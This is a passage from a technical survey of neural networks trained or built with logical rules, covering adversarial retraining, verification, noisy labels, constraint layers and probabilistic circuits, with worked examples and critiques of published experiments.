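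An attack breaks the rule "if a sign is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign" only if it removes the label "stop" while the probes for "red" and "octagonal" both still respond. An ordinary attack on the label might also suppress "red", which would leave the rule intact. An attack can break the rule "if a sign is not octagonal, it is not a stop sign" while the network still labels the image "stop", as long as the octagon probe no longer responds. An ordinary attack would never return that image, because its label has not changed.

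Dankworth and Schwalbe proved that an attack on the rule "if these concepts are present, the label is l" has no more successful outcomes than an ordinary attack on l. Every output that breaks the rule lacks the label l, so it also counts as a success for the ordinary attack, but an output can lack l without breaking the rule. The proof does not show that rule-breaking outputs are easier to find or better for retraining. They hypothesized the retraining benefit but did not test it in experiments.

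The experiments came a year later in a paper with the same main title. In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) tested five types of network on MNIST and German road signs. They retrained each network on equal numbers of unaltered and attacked images. The attacked images came from ordinary PGD, from the attack on the rules, or, as a control, from a reversed attack that made images satisfy the rules better. The researchers scored the networks by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for perfect classification.

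On road signs altered by PGD, the networks scored at most 0.114 before retraining. Afterwards they scored 0.667 to 0.943 with PGD retraining and 0.664 to 0.938 with rule-based retraining. The two methods were about equal for two networks, and PGD retraining scored 0.08 to 0.18 higher for the other three. Retraining on rule violations therefore also helps against ordinary attacks. But retraining on the reversed attack did as well or better for two of the five networks, so much of the benefit may come from training on altered images of any kind.

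These scores probably overstate robustness. The attack budget, ε = 0.3, was about ten times that of the usual tests on colour photographs, yet three of the PGD-retrained networks scored the same on attacked MNIST digits as on clean ones. This suggests that the researchers made the attacked images for the original networks and reused them on the retrained ones. Attacks made for the retrained networks could cause more errors.

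To test whether networks rely on spurious cues, the researchers added a small coloured square to each road sign, with a different colour for each class. A network could then learn the colour and ignore the sign. The table gives F1 on the original data for networks trained with the squares.

| Network | Before retraining | PGD | Attack on rules | Reversed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.964 |
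| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.862 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.925 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.991 |

Dankworth and colleagues report a significant improvement over PGD for the larger models. The largest difference is 0.020, for ResNet-8, whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05 between runs. All three kinds of retraining removed nearly all of the dependence on the squares. The comparison does not include retraining on unaltered images alone, so it cannot show how much of the recovery required an attack.

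The rules and probes were also imperfect. One listed rule equates "no entry" with any round white sign with a red border, but speed limit signs also fit that description. The probe for the word "STOP" had an F1 between 0.196 and 0.904, depending on the network. Retraining then changed the hidden layers that the fixed probes relied on, a problem Dankworth and Schwalbe had anticipated. In VGG-16, after retraining on rule violations, the octagon probe's F1 fell from 1.0 to 0.635 and the "STOP" probe's from 0.904 to 0.018. Because a rule over concepts constrains only the probes' outputs, it has little connection to the actual sign when a probe is this inaccurate.

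A further test used a small language model that judges whether code has a security flaw. Under the rule, code is vulnerable if it contains an unsafe memory operation and, for example, lacks a bounds check. The attacks rewrote the code without changing what it does. Fine-tuning on ordinary attacks lowered F1 on the unaltered test set from 0.569 to 0.423, while fine-tuning on rule violations gave 0.587. The gain over the original model is smaller than the variation between runs, so the clearer result is that fine-tuning on rule violations avoided the drop caused by ordinary attacks. The published scores for this task do not measure resistance to attack.

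### From searching to proving

All these results depend on a search, which can miss violations. Only a formal verifier can show that there are none, because it has to account for every point in the region.

A tiny network shows how this works. It has one input x between 0 and 2 and two rectifiers, and its output is

y = max(0, x − 1) + max(0, 1 − x)

The rule is y ≤ 1.5. Each rectifier can reach 1 on its own, so adding their separate limits gives y ≤ 2, which is too weak to prove the rule. The verifier then splits the region at x = 1. The second rectifier is off above that point and the first is off below it, so y is at most 1 on both sides. The rule therefore holds throughout the region.

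In their 2026 experiments, Flinkow and colleagues found an even wider gap between attack results and proofs than for the clothing rule. The rule required the correct digit to keep the highest logit within ε = 0.2. For networks trained with Gödel logic, PGD found no violation for 94.7% of the test images. On a random sample of the test images, the verifier proved the rule for none, left 0.4% undecided and found violations for the rest. Of the seven logics, Quantitative Linear Logic led to by far the most proofs but had the lowest score under attack, 67.7%.

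The likely reason is that the Gödel loss, like DL2's, is flat where the rule holds. This weakens both the inner search during training and the final attack, so the network was never trained to correct the violations that the search missed.

Proofs become slow because the number of cases can double with each rectifier that might be either on or off within the region. At one millisecond per case, 15 such rectifiers take about 33 seconds, 20 take 17 minutes and 40 take 35 years. Good verifiers rule out most combinations without checking them individually, but the worst-case time still grows exponentially. Verification doesn't stop being practical at a fixed network size, because the difficulty also depends on ε. With a very small ε, most rectifiers stay on or stay off throughout the region, so a large network may be easier to verify than a small one with a larger ε. Flinkow and colleagues allowed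 30 seconds per image, and even for their small networks the verifier left 30.0% of the images undecided in the Quantitative Linear Logic experiment.

Verification is most useful when the network has few inputs and the region has a physical meaning. A proof of the ACAS Xu rule covers every combination of sensor readings in the region, which is more useful than a proof that covers only the images near one example of a digit. Engineers can also use the same written rule for training and verification, and retrain the network when the proof fails.

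## Training with rules when labels or measurements are wrong

A network trained only on labels cannot tell wrong labels from right ones and eventually memorises both. A rule adds a training signal that does not come from the annotator. Noise-resistant losses reduce the influence of any label that contradicts a confident prediction by the network. A rule counteracts a label only when the label conflicts with another of the network's predictions about the same example.

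### One wrong label

Suppose an annotator labels a round speed-limit sign "stop". Let a be the network's probability for "stop" and b its probability for "octagon". Many other round signs with correct shape labels keep b at 0.01. Cross-entropy on the wrong label pushes the "stop" logit up, while the octagon rule, applied as a semantic loss with weight λ, pushes it down:

push from the label: 1 − a

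push from the rule: λ · (1 − b) · a(1 − a) / (1 − a(1 − b))

If the network has memorised the label and a is 0.99, the label's push is only 0.01, compared with 0.49 for the rule when λ = 1. The rule can therefore overturn a memorised label that the other training data no longer affects. As a falls, the label pushes harder, until the two balance at a(1 − b) = 1/(1 + λ). With the product penalty, they balance at a(1 − b) = 1/λ, but if λ is too small they never balance.

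| λ | Final "stop", semantic loss | Final "stop", product penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.92 | close to 1 |
| 1 | 0.51 | close to 1 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The rule overturns the wrong label only if λ exceeds about 1 with semantic loss or 2 with the product penalty. The product penalty is also much slower, as it was for the confident violation.

The balance for semantic loss is the same as for the correctly labelled stop sign in the discussion of rule weights, where the octagon output was wrong. A larger λ gives the network's shape output more weight relative to the label, whichever is right. The correction also depends on the other round signs keeping b low. Otherwise, the network could satisfy both the wrong label and the rule by classifying the sign as octagonal. If the annotator had also marked the sign as octagonal, the two wrong labels would satisfy the rule, so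 it would correct neither.

### Combining rules with several annotators

Many datasets have several labels per example, often from online workers of uneven quality. Their disagreements help show who is reliable. Logic-LNCL, which Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Noisy Crowd Labels with Logics*, introduced, combines this information with rules. It takes the majority vote as its first estimate of each true label, then repeats five steps:

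1. Train the network for one pass over the data, using the current estimates as labels. An estimate can be divided, such as 70% positive and 30% negative.
2. Update each annotator's error rates. For example, the rate at which an annotator writes "negative" for positive sentences is the share of "negative" among that person's answers on sentences currently estimated to be positive.
3. Use Bayes' theorem to combine the network's prediction with the annotators' labels. The new estimate for each possible label t is proportional to p(t) times the probability that each annotator would have answered as they did if t were true.
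4. Adjust this estimate, q(t), to the rules:

   r(t) ∝ q(t) · exp(−C · Σ w · (1 − v(t)))

The sum runs over the rules. v(t) is a rule's truth value if the label is t, w is the rule's weight, and C sets how strongly the rules count overall.
5. Mix the two estimates as (1 − k) · q + k · r and use the result as the labels for the next pass.

The formula in step 4 is the exact solution to the problem of keeping r close to q, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, while limiting rule violations. C sets the penalty for violating a rule.

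Under one rule for film reviews, the clause after "but" determines the overall sentiment of a sentence of the form "A but B". Suppose three workers judge the sentence "The cast is charming, but the story drags". Two call it positive and one negative, and each worker is right 70% of the time. If the network is undecided, Bayes' theorem gives "positive" a probability of 0.7. The network gives the clause "the story drags" a 0.1 probability of being positive. With C = 5 and w = 1, step 4 multiplies "positive" by 0.011 and "negative" by 0.607, which leaves "positive" at 0.04. With k = 0.5, the label for the next pass gives "positive" a probability of 0.37, so it now favours "negative" despite the majority vote.

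This rule depends partly on the annotators, because the network learned from their labels to classify the second clause. The rule applies what the network learned about simple sentences to harder ones. In both experiments, k starts near zero and grows with each pass, so the rules have little influence until the network has learned something.

The film review data had 4,999 training sentences with 27,747 labels from 203 workers. The other task was to mark the names of people, places and organisations in 5,985 sentences, with labels from 47 workers whose F1 scores ranged from 18% to 89%. Its rules stated which tags could follow which. For example, a word tagged as inside an organisation's name must follow a word tagged as the beginning or inside of such a name.

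| Training method | Film reviews, accuracy | Names, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 78.1% | 53.9% |
| Estimated labels, no rules | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Logic-LNCL, network alone | 78.9% | 62.7% |
| Logic-LNCL, rules also applied to new predictions | 79.2% | 64.1% |
| True labels | 79.3% | 73.0% |

On film reviews, the improvement was statistically significant over 50 runs but smaller than one percentage point. With more than five labels per sentence, annotator errors were easy to correct without rules, and even perfect labels would have added only 0.8 points. On names, the rules recovered 4 of the 13 points lost to labelling errors and raised the F1 of the estimated training labels from 75.3% to 79.1%. The margin over competing methods was smaller because an older method had already reached 62.6% on the same task.

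The rules helped the two tasks in different ways. When the researchers trained on majority votes and applied the "but" rule only to finished predictions, accuracy on film reviews was 78.8%, almost the same as for the network trained with Logic-LNCL. Most of that gain therefore did not require cleaner labels. On names, doing the same with the tag rules lowered F1 from 53.9% to 46.8%, and adjusting the majority votes to the rules before training lowered it to 47.7%. When the researchers instead adjusted labels that an existing method had estimated from the annotators' error rates, F1 was 61.7%, compared with 60.1% without rules. The tag rules therefore needed better initial labels than the majority vote, and re-estimating the labels during training added about one more point.

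### Ordered and bounded measurements

Measurements can be wrong too, and rules about them often concern order or range. In 2018, Muralidhar, Islam and colleagues, in *Incorporating Prior Domain Knowledge into Deep Neural Networks*, proposed domain-adapted networks, which add one of two penalties to the squared error. For a prediction ŷ and a valid range from y(min) to y(max), the penalty is

max(0, y(min) − ŷ) + max(0, ŷ − y(max))

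For two inputs x₁ < x₂ whose outputs should rise in the same order, it is

max(0, ŷ₁ − ŷ₂)

Suppose a slow car brakes in 10 metres and a faster one in 20, but someone swaps the two distances when recording them. A network that fits both records predicts 20 metres for the slower car and 10 for the faster one. Adding the order penalty with weight λ changes these predictions to 20 − λ/2 and 10 + λ/2, for weights up to 10. A weight of 1 gives 19.5 and 10.5, and a weight of 10 or more gives 15 for both. The penalty is then zero because the predictions are no longer in the wrong order. The penalty can remove the inversion, but the network can learn the right distances only from correctly recorded cars.

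The researchers tested the penalties on a synthetic function and on oxygen's solubility in seawater, which rises with pressure. The temperatures, salinities and pressures came from a float in the North Atlantic, but they calculated the solubilities with a formula. In each test, they either corrupted 10% to 50% of the data or kept the noise fixed and used only 10% to 50% of the training data. The table gives the average reduction in error compared with the same network without the penalty. The second column shows whether they used noisy or clean validation data to select the best version of each network.

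| Rule and data | Selected on | Varying noise | Varying amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range, synthetic | Noisy data | 14.7% | 23.0% |
| Order, synthetic | Noisy data | 32.7% | 28.1% |
| Order, synthetic | Clean data | 42.7% | 18.3% |
| Order, oxygen | Noisy data | 7.2% | 4.1% |
| Order, oxygen | Clean data | 13.2% | 10.9% |

The penalty usually helped more as noise increased. For oxygen, when models were selected on clean data, it reduced the error by 8% at 10% noise and by 17% at 50% noise. In another test, adding temperature and salinity rules to the pressure rule gave the lowest error. The plain network did better in one case, the synthetic order task with clean validation data and the least training data.

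These tests favoured the penalties. For the order rule, Muralidhar and colleagues added noise by swapping outputs that should be in order, so every error was one the rule could detect. A sensor that reads 10% too high would preserve the order, so the penalty would not correct its error. For the range rule, they swapped the two inputs before calculating the output. As the paper describes it, this produces unusual examples of the right function rather than wrong measurements.

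The valid range was also narrow, at one standard deviation either side of the mean. In a roughly bell-shaped distribution, about a third of correct values fall outside that range. Yet the paper states that no test value did, which would mean the test left out the cases where the rule was wrong. The researchers also chose the penalty's weight from a plot of test error, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they should.

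### Degraded data without tailored errors

The benefits were much smaller in a study whose errors did not depend on the rules. *An Empirical Study on the Robustness of Knowledge Injection Techniques* (Rafanelli, Magnini and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of adding rules to a network. KILL adds a penalty to the loss, KINS attaches trainable modules that imitate the rules to an existing network, and KBANN builds the whole network from the rules. The tasks were to classify breast tumours, splice junctions in DNA and personal incomes from census data. The experiments removed up to 95% of the training examples, added random noise to the inputs, or changed up to 90% of the labels, and each was repeated 30 times.

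With three methods and three datasets, each kind of damage gave nine comparisons with an ordinary network. The table counts the results at the usual 5% significance level:

| Damage to the training data | Rules better | Rules worse | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing examples | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Noisy inputs | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Wrong labels | 1 | 0 | 8 |

The penalty method, KILL, did not differ significantly from the ordinary network in any of its nine comparisons. The paper still concludes that methods like KILL tolerate wrong labels better. It bases this on its own robustness score, a ratio where values above 1 favour the network with rules. For wrong labels, KILL scored 1.02, 1.00 and 1.17 on the three datasets, but the p-values for its accuracy were 1.0, 1.0 and 0.74, so the accuracy data do not support the conclusion. The tests compare average accuracies at only 11 to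 20 levels of damage, so they could have missed a small benefit, but not a large and consistent one.

The exception for wrong labels was KBANN on splice junctions. With 90% of the labels wrong, it was still nearly 70% accurate, while the other networks dropped to about 20%. Always choosing the most common class would have given 52%. Rafanelli and colleagues attribute the result to how strongly KBANN adheres to its rules. This may also explain why KBANN did worse than the ordinary network on splice junctions when examples were missing, because the rules described only one of the three classes well. KBANN showed no such resistance to wrong labels on the other two datasets, whose rules the researchers had written themselves.

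Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025), in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, also found that rules do not generally compensate for scarce data. They studied systems in which a network recognises concepts and a logic program derives the answer, with tasks ranging from handwritten digits to leaves and speech. When training data was limited, the logic program alone made a system more dependable only on tasks with known logical operations and a strong imbalance between classes. One such task is adding five handwritten digits, where very high and very low sums are rare.

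### How an imperfect rule limits accuracy

A rule can be almost as unreliable as the labels it is meant to correct. Yang and Ren (2022), in *Informed Learning by Wide Neural Networks*, analysed this problem mathematically for networks with very wide layers. In their analysis, the network learns a compromise between the labels and the rule near labelled examples. With squared errors, for instance, a label of 12 with weight 0.75 and a rule-based estimate of 10 with weight 0.25 give a prediction of 11.5. Where there are no labels nearby, the rule alone determines the prediction.

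In simplified form, their bound on the error on new examples is

error ≤ (1 − λ) · Q(label) + λ · Q(rule) + terms that shrink with more data

Q(rule) is the error of a network that has learned the knowledge perfectly. Q(label) is the error that remains after a network has learned the labels, including any correction the knowledge makes to them. More data doesn't reduce either error.

Let τ be the largest acceptable error. If Q(rule) is no larger than τ, the network needs no labels at all, only enough unlabelled examples on which to apply the knowledge. If Q(rule) is larger, Yang and Ren set λ to τ/Q(rule), and the number of labels needed, as a share of the number needed without knowledge, is

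(1 − τ/Q(rule))²

For a target error of 0.1, this gives:

| Error of the knowledge | λ | Labels still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | 1 | None |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 56% |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 81% |

This works only if τ/Q(rule) + τ/Q(label) is at least 1. If the rule error is 0.4 and the label error is 0.2, the sum is 0.75, and the theory cannot guarantee the target for any λ or any amount of data. Even when the condition holds, the guarantee ignores constant factors, and the two error terms can add up to twice the target.

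The bound also shows why a rule weight that helps on a small dataset may be too high for a larger one, where the rule can add error. With λ = 0.5, an error of 0.2 for the knowledge and 0.05 for the labels, the bound never falls below 0.125, however much data there is. With enough labels, setting λ to zero would bring it close to 0.05, the error of the labels alone. The actual error may be lower than the bound.

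In this theory, a vague rule also counts as imperfect. In their experiments, Yang and Ren gave networks upper and lower limits on a mathematical function's values and treated wider limits as worse knowledge. The limits reduced the error most when labels were few and noisy. With 400 labels and a well-chosen weight, noisy labels gave almost the same error as clean ones. The experiments don't fully match the theory, because penalties for leaving a range don't meet its assumptions and its proof requires far wider networks than engineers use.

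### Wrong rules and exceptions

Chen and colleagues deliberately replaced their rules with worse ones. For film reviews, they replaced "but" with "however", a weaker sign of a change in sentiment. Accuracy was 78.8%, slightly above the 78.5% without rules. For tagging names, they used rules that allowed each tag to follow only one other tag. For example, "inside an organisation's name" could come only after "beginning of an organisation's name", which excludes names of more than two words. The network's F1 fell to 50.7%, more than nine points lower than when it was trained without rules. When they also applied the incomplete rules to new predictions, F1 fell to 1.2%.

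The estimated training labels scored 75.1% with the incomplete rules, only slightly below the 75.3% without rules. Each training sentence had labels from several annotators, which could outweigh the rules, but new sentences had no annotator labels.

When a rule has exceptions, violations are harder to diagnose, because a correct label on an exceptional case breaks the rule just as a wrong label on an ordinary case does. In the worked example, λ = 4 lowered a wrong "stop" label to 0.20, and it would do the same to a correct "stop" label on a Japanese stop sign, which is triangular. Whether the rule helps overall depends partly on which case is more common. If 2% of the photographs carry a wrong "stop" label and 1% show Japanese stop signs, two of every three violations are labelling errors, but if the training data comes mainly from Japan, most violations are correct labels.

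An engineer can allow for exceptions by lowering the rule's weight. In Logic-LNCL's formula, a fully violated rule divides the odds of a label by exp(C · w). With C = 5 and a weight w of 1, the odds are divided by 148, which is appropriate if the rule is independent evidence that is right 99.3% of the time. If it is right only 90% of the time, the odds should be divided by 9, which requires a weight of about 0.44. However, a single weight applies equally to all cases, including exceptions that are easy to recognise, such as photographs taken in Japan.

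### Learning how far to trust a rule

Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *Training Neural Networks with Classification Rules for Incorporating Domain Knowledge*, let a second network choose the weights for each example. If g(j) is the weight of rule j and the weights sum to 1, the loss is

task loss + λ · Σⱼ g(j) · rule loss(j) + β · KL(g, prior)

The last term keeps the weights close to a prior, the engineer's initial judgement of how reliable each rule is. Without it, the loss is lowest when all the weight is on the rule with the smallest loss. The network already satisfies that rule best, so it adds the least to training. A true rule that contradicts memorised wrong labels has a large loss and would lose its weight just as a false rule would. With the last term, the best weights are proportional to the prior times exp(−λ · rule loss/β). For two equally trusted rules with losses of 0.1 and 0.5,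 and λ = β = 1, the weights are 0.60 and 0.40.

The researchers tested this method on health records, using three rules: above certain thresholds, the risk of cardiovascular disease rises with blood pressure, age and body mass index. The prior put all its weight on blood pressure. The table gives accuracy for different shares of the training data, down to 0.1%, which is about seven patients.

| Training data | No rules | Blood pressure rule only | Equal weights | Learned weights |
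|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 56.6% | 62.2% | 65.8% | 68.6% |
| 2.5% | 70.2% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 71.5% |
| 100% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 72.9% | 73.2% |

With very little data, learned rule weights raised accuracy by 12 percentage points over training without rules, but with all the data the gain was only 0.1 points. Much of the advantage over equal weights came from the prior. With a prior that treated the rules equally, learned weights reached 66.7%, less than a point above fixed equal weights. Without the prior term, they reached 64.3%, which is below fixed equal weights. Zhang and colleagues did not add wrong labels or false rules, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would reject a bad rule.

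Another option is to treat the rule as one more annotator. Logic-LNCL estimates each person's error rates, but the engineer sets the rules' weights by hand. Chen and colleagues point to related work in which hand-written programs label the data and similar methods estimate the true labels from the programs' labels. With this approach, a rule that often disagreed with the estimated labels would automatically get less weight. The estimates would still be reliable only if the annotators made different mistakes. If most of them mistake the same round sign for a stop sign, or an attacker has tampered with their labels, the estimate matches the majority's label and the method treats the rule as wrong for disagreeing.

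## Building rules into the model

If a rule is applied only during training, the finished network may still break it, because a wrong label can outweigh the rule or the network may not learn to follow it for some inputs. Two designs make violations impossible. One adds a final layer that outputs only what the rules allow. The other trains a network to recognise concepts, such as digits or shapes, and uses a separate reasoning procedure to derive the answer from them.

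### A layer for class hierarchies

The layer that keeps the "animal" score at least as high as the "cat" score comes from *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2020). If the network's own probabilities are h(cat) and h(animal), the layer outputs

cat = h(cat)

animal = max(h(animal), h(cat))

In a larger hierarchy, each class takes the highest score among itself and all the classes below it. The system then cannot accept "cat" and reject "animal", whatever threshold is used.

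Engineers can apply the same correction to an already trained network. Training with the layer in place works better, but ordinary cross-entropy then causes a problem. Suppose a photograph shows a dog, so the labels are "animal" and "not a cat", and the network gives h(cat) = 0.3 and h(animal) = 0.1. The layer raises the animal score to 0.3 by copying the cat score, so both labels now affect the cat logit. "Not a cat" contributes a gradient of 0.3 and "animal" contributes −0.7. The total is −0.4, so training raises the cat score for a photograph of a dog, while the animal logit gets no gradient.

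The problem grows with the depth of the hierarchy. If n correct classes above "cat" copy its score, training lowers that score only when it exceeds n/(n + 1), which is 0.91 for ten classes. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz therefore changed the loss so that a class labeled as present can copy a score only from subclasses that are also labeled as present. In the dog example, the loss for "animal" then uses that class's own score of 0.1. The gradients are 0.3 on the cat logit and −0.9 on the animal logit, so training lowers the cat score and raises the animal score.

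This method beat all its competitors on 17 of 20 standard datasets. Sixteen of the 20 were about the functions of genes. For eight of the gene datasets, validation results were compared using the average area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The average was 0.225 with correction after training, 0.237 with the layer in place during training, and 0.241 with both the layer and the new loss. A follow-up, *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021), therefore treats the layer and its loss as a single design.

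The layer also passes errors up the class hierarchy. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a lorry so that h(cat) rises from 0.05 to 0.9, while h(animal) stays at 0.05. The layer then raises the probability of animal to 0.9, which makes the output consistent but hides the contradiction that would have exposed the attack.

### Semantic probabilistic layers

Taking a maximum works for hierarchies but not for a rule such as "the chosen squares form an unbroken path across the map". Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, designed a layer for any rule that propositional logic can express. For an input x and a combination of labels y, it computes

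p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here q is the network's own probability for the combination, c is 1 if the combination obeys the rules and 0 if it doesn't, and Z is the sum of q · c over all combinations. The layer sets the probability of each forbidden combination to 0 and rescales the other probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "animal" 0.2, and treats them as independent:

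| Cat | Animal | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Yes | No | 0.72 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| No | No | 0.08 | 0.29 |

The probabilities of the allowed combinations add up to Z = 0.28, which is the probability that the rule holds. Semantic loss would train the network to raise this value. After rescaling, "cat" has a probability of 0.64 and "animal" 0.71, whereas the hierarchy layer would give both 0.9. With rescaling, the low score for "animal" therefore counts as evidence against "cat".

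The layer can also learn that some labels tend to occur together, so it does not have to treat labels as independent. To avoid listing every combination, Ahmed and colleagues represent q and c as circuits of sums and products. Computing time grows with the product of the two circuits' sizes, so it depends on how compactly a program can compile the rules.

They tested the layer on four kinds of task. The first was to find the shortest path through a small grid with missing links. The second was to predict how a person would rank four kinds of sushi from that person's ranking of six others. The third was to find the lowest-weight path across a map from the game Warcraft II, and the fourth was to assign labels from class hierarchies, mostly of gene functions. The table shows how many outputs obeyed the rules and how many were exactly right for the first three tasks.

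| Task | Measure | No rules | Semantic loss | Semantic probabilistic layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid path | Obeys the rules | 7.0% | 75.2% | 100% |
| | Exactly right | 5.6% | 28.5% | 37.6% |
| Sushi ranking | Obeys the rules | 2.7% | 69.8% | 100% |
| | Exactly right | 1.0% | 15.0% | 20.8% |
| Warcraft path | Obeys the rules | 56.9% | 61.2% | 100% |
| | Exactly right | 55.0% | 59.4% | 78.2% |

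The layer gave the most correct answers on all three tasks, but predictions that satisfy every constraint can still often be wrong. All the sushi predictions were valid rankings, yet 79% of them were incorrect. On the eight gene datasets in the fourth task, every output respected the hierarchy, but only 2% to 8% matched the true set of labels. Not every error was serious, since the wrong Warcraft paths were typically almost as good as the best one. All these figures come from ordinary test data, so they don't measure resistance to attack.

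### Deriving the answer from concepts

The second construction separates recognition from reasoning. A network estimates the probability of each concept z in the input x, and a program derives the answer y:

P(y | x) = Σ p(z | x), summed over all concepts z from which the rules derive y

DeepProbLog, a system from 2018, connects a neural network to a logic program. Suppose the task is to add a handwritten 5, given as a picture, to the known number 8. If the network gives the digit 5 a probability of 0.9 and the digit 6 a probability of 0.1, the program gives 13 a probability of 0.9 and 14 a probability of 0.1. The program always adds correctly, but if an attacker alters the picture so that the network recognises a 7, the program outputs 15 instead of 13.

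A neural probabilistic circuit replaces the hand-written program with probabilities learned from data. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, studied how such a system behaves under attack. It has two parts, trained separately. A neural network, the attribute recogniser, estimates attributes such as colour, shape and symbol. A probabilistic circuit learns how likely each class is for each combination of attributes. For K attributes, the score of class y is

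P(y | x) = Σₐ P(a₁ | x) · … · P(a_K | x) · P(y | a)

where the sum runs over all combinations a.

Their first theorem limits how far an attack can move this prediction. It measures changes by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the attributes are independent given the image, then

change in class probabilities ≤ change in the joint attribute probabilities ≤ sum of the changes for each attribute

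Suppose an attack lowers the probability of the correct value from 0.95 to 0.85 for each of three attributes. The individual changes add up to 0.3, but the joint probability of all three correct values falls from 0.857 to 0.614, so the class probabilities cannot change by more than 0.243.

The theorem supports a narrower claim than Chen and Zhao's conclusion that the robustness of the whole model depends only on the recogniser and that adding the circuit does not reduce it. The same limit holds for any fixed table of P(y | a), even a badly wrong one, because no such table can enlarge the difference between two distributions. The limit is also of little use against a strong attack. If the attack lowers the probability of a single attribute from 0.99 to 0.01, the theorem allows the class probabilities to change by up to 0.98.

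### Tolerating a wrong attribute

Chen and Zhao also changed how the system combines its two parts so that, like an error-correcting code, it can recover from some wrong attributes. The method first assigns each combination of attributes that is common in the training data to its most probable class. If combinations from different classes always differ in at least d attributes, it sets a radius r = (d − 1)/2, rounded down. It then adds to each class the uncommon combinations that differ from one of the class's own in at most r attributes. The new score adds up the probabilities of all the combinations assigned to each class before using the circuit.

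For example, a stop sign (red, octagonal, with a word) and a priority sign (yellow, diamond-shaped, blank) differ in three attributes, so r = 1, and any combination with at least two stop-sign attributes belongs to "stop". If the recogniser gives each stop-sign attribute a probability of 0.95, the stop neighbourhood has a probability of 0.993. An attack that lowers "red" to 0.05 reduces this only to 0.907. In the original system, the same attack would put most of the weight on a yellow octagon with a word, a combination for which the circuit has no examples. But if the attack also lowers "octagonal" to 0.05, the priority sign's neighbourhood has a probability of 0.907, and the system misclassifies the stop sign with high confidence.

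The experiments used images of three or five digits, classified by their sum, as well as synthetic faces and a selection of German road signs. Chen and Zhao restricted the combinations of attributes so that classes differed in at least three to five of them. All systems were at least 98.5% accurate on clean images. On the five-digit task, a PGD attack on one digit with a budget of 0.11 reduced the original circuit's accuracy to below 40%, while the modified circuit stayed above 80%. On the three-digit task, the modified circuit was up to 45 percentage points more accurate than the best alternative when one digit was attacked. Its advantage tended to shrink when the attack covered more attributes than the radius allows.

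Both versions of the circuit resisted the attacks about equally well on faces and on road signs. On road signs, however, their advantage over other concept-based systems gradually disappeared as the attack budget grew. Attacking one attribute of a sign also made the recogniser worse at identifying the others, perhaps because it had learned to use one attribute as a clue to another. In this dataset, for instance, every diamond-shaped sign is white. Adversarial training of the recogniser reduced this side effect and made both versions more robust.

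Another experiment shows why stability alone is a poor goal. When the researchers widened the radius on the five-digit task to 5, every neighbourhood contained every combination. The system's output no longer depended on the image, so no attack could change it, and accuracy was 29.9% with or without an attack.

The results may overstate robustness because the attacks were designed to cause the recogniser to make errors on chosen attributes, not to change the final class. An adaptive attacker would look for the change that moves the attributes into another class's neighbourhood. The results may also overstate robustness because real classes often differ in only one or two attributes. Two speed-limit signs, for example, can differ only in the number, which gives a radius of zero.

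### Comparisons with ordinary networks under attack

Richards and colleagues found in 2025 that logic programs seldom make up for scarce data. They also tested how well systems with these programs resist attack. They used Scallop, a language that connects networks to logic programs and saves computation by keeping only the k most probable derivations. They compared each system with an ordinary counterpart that had the same basic network but used more trained layers in place of the program. The PGD attacks had full access to both systems, including the program. The table gives accuracy for k = 3. The figures under attack are calculated from the published share of accuracy lost.

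| Task | Clean, ordinary | Clean, with program | Attacked, ordinary | Attacked, with program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 98.4% | 98.6% | 90.5% | 94.2% |
| Sum of three digits | 97.5% | 97.8% | 79.9% | 91.3% |
| Sum of five digits | 28.3% | 96.3% | 0.3% | 86.3% |
| Number of 3s and 4s among five digits | 97.5% | 98.1% | 66.9% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 77.2% | 71.3% | 2.2% | 4.1% |
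| Leaves | 86.3% | 81.8% | 34.5% | 24.1% |
| Pathfinder | 72.6% | 73.4% | 20.8% | 0.7% |
| Spoken words | 86.2% | 84.8% | 29.0% | 11.1% |

The program helped on all the digit tasks. The result for the sum of five digits exaggerates the benefit, since the ordinary network never learned that task. Counting 3s and 4s is a fairer test because both systems were about equally accurate on clean images, and the program still preserved 22 percentage points of accuracy. It also helped against natural corruptions such as fog and blur. With these corruptions, the ordinary network lost 48% of its accuracy on sums of three digits, while the system with a program lost 35%.

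On the other tasks, the program did not make the system usefully more robust. For CIFAR-10, the network predicted 11 concepts, such as "has wheels", and a knowledge base used them to assign one of ten classes. Some of the concepts were not visible in the picture. For example, a plane in flight may not show its wheels. Richards and colleagues write that the ordinary network remained more accurate under attack, but in their results every version had an accuracy between 2% and 4%, below the 10% expected from guessing. For leaves, the concepts (shape, margin and texture) were visible, but the ordinary network was still clearly more robust.

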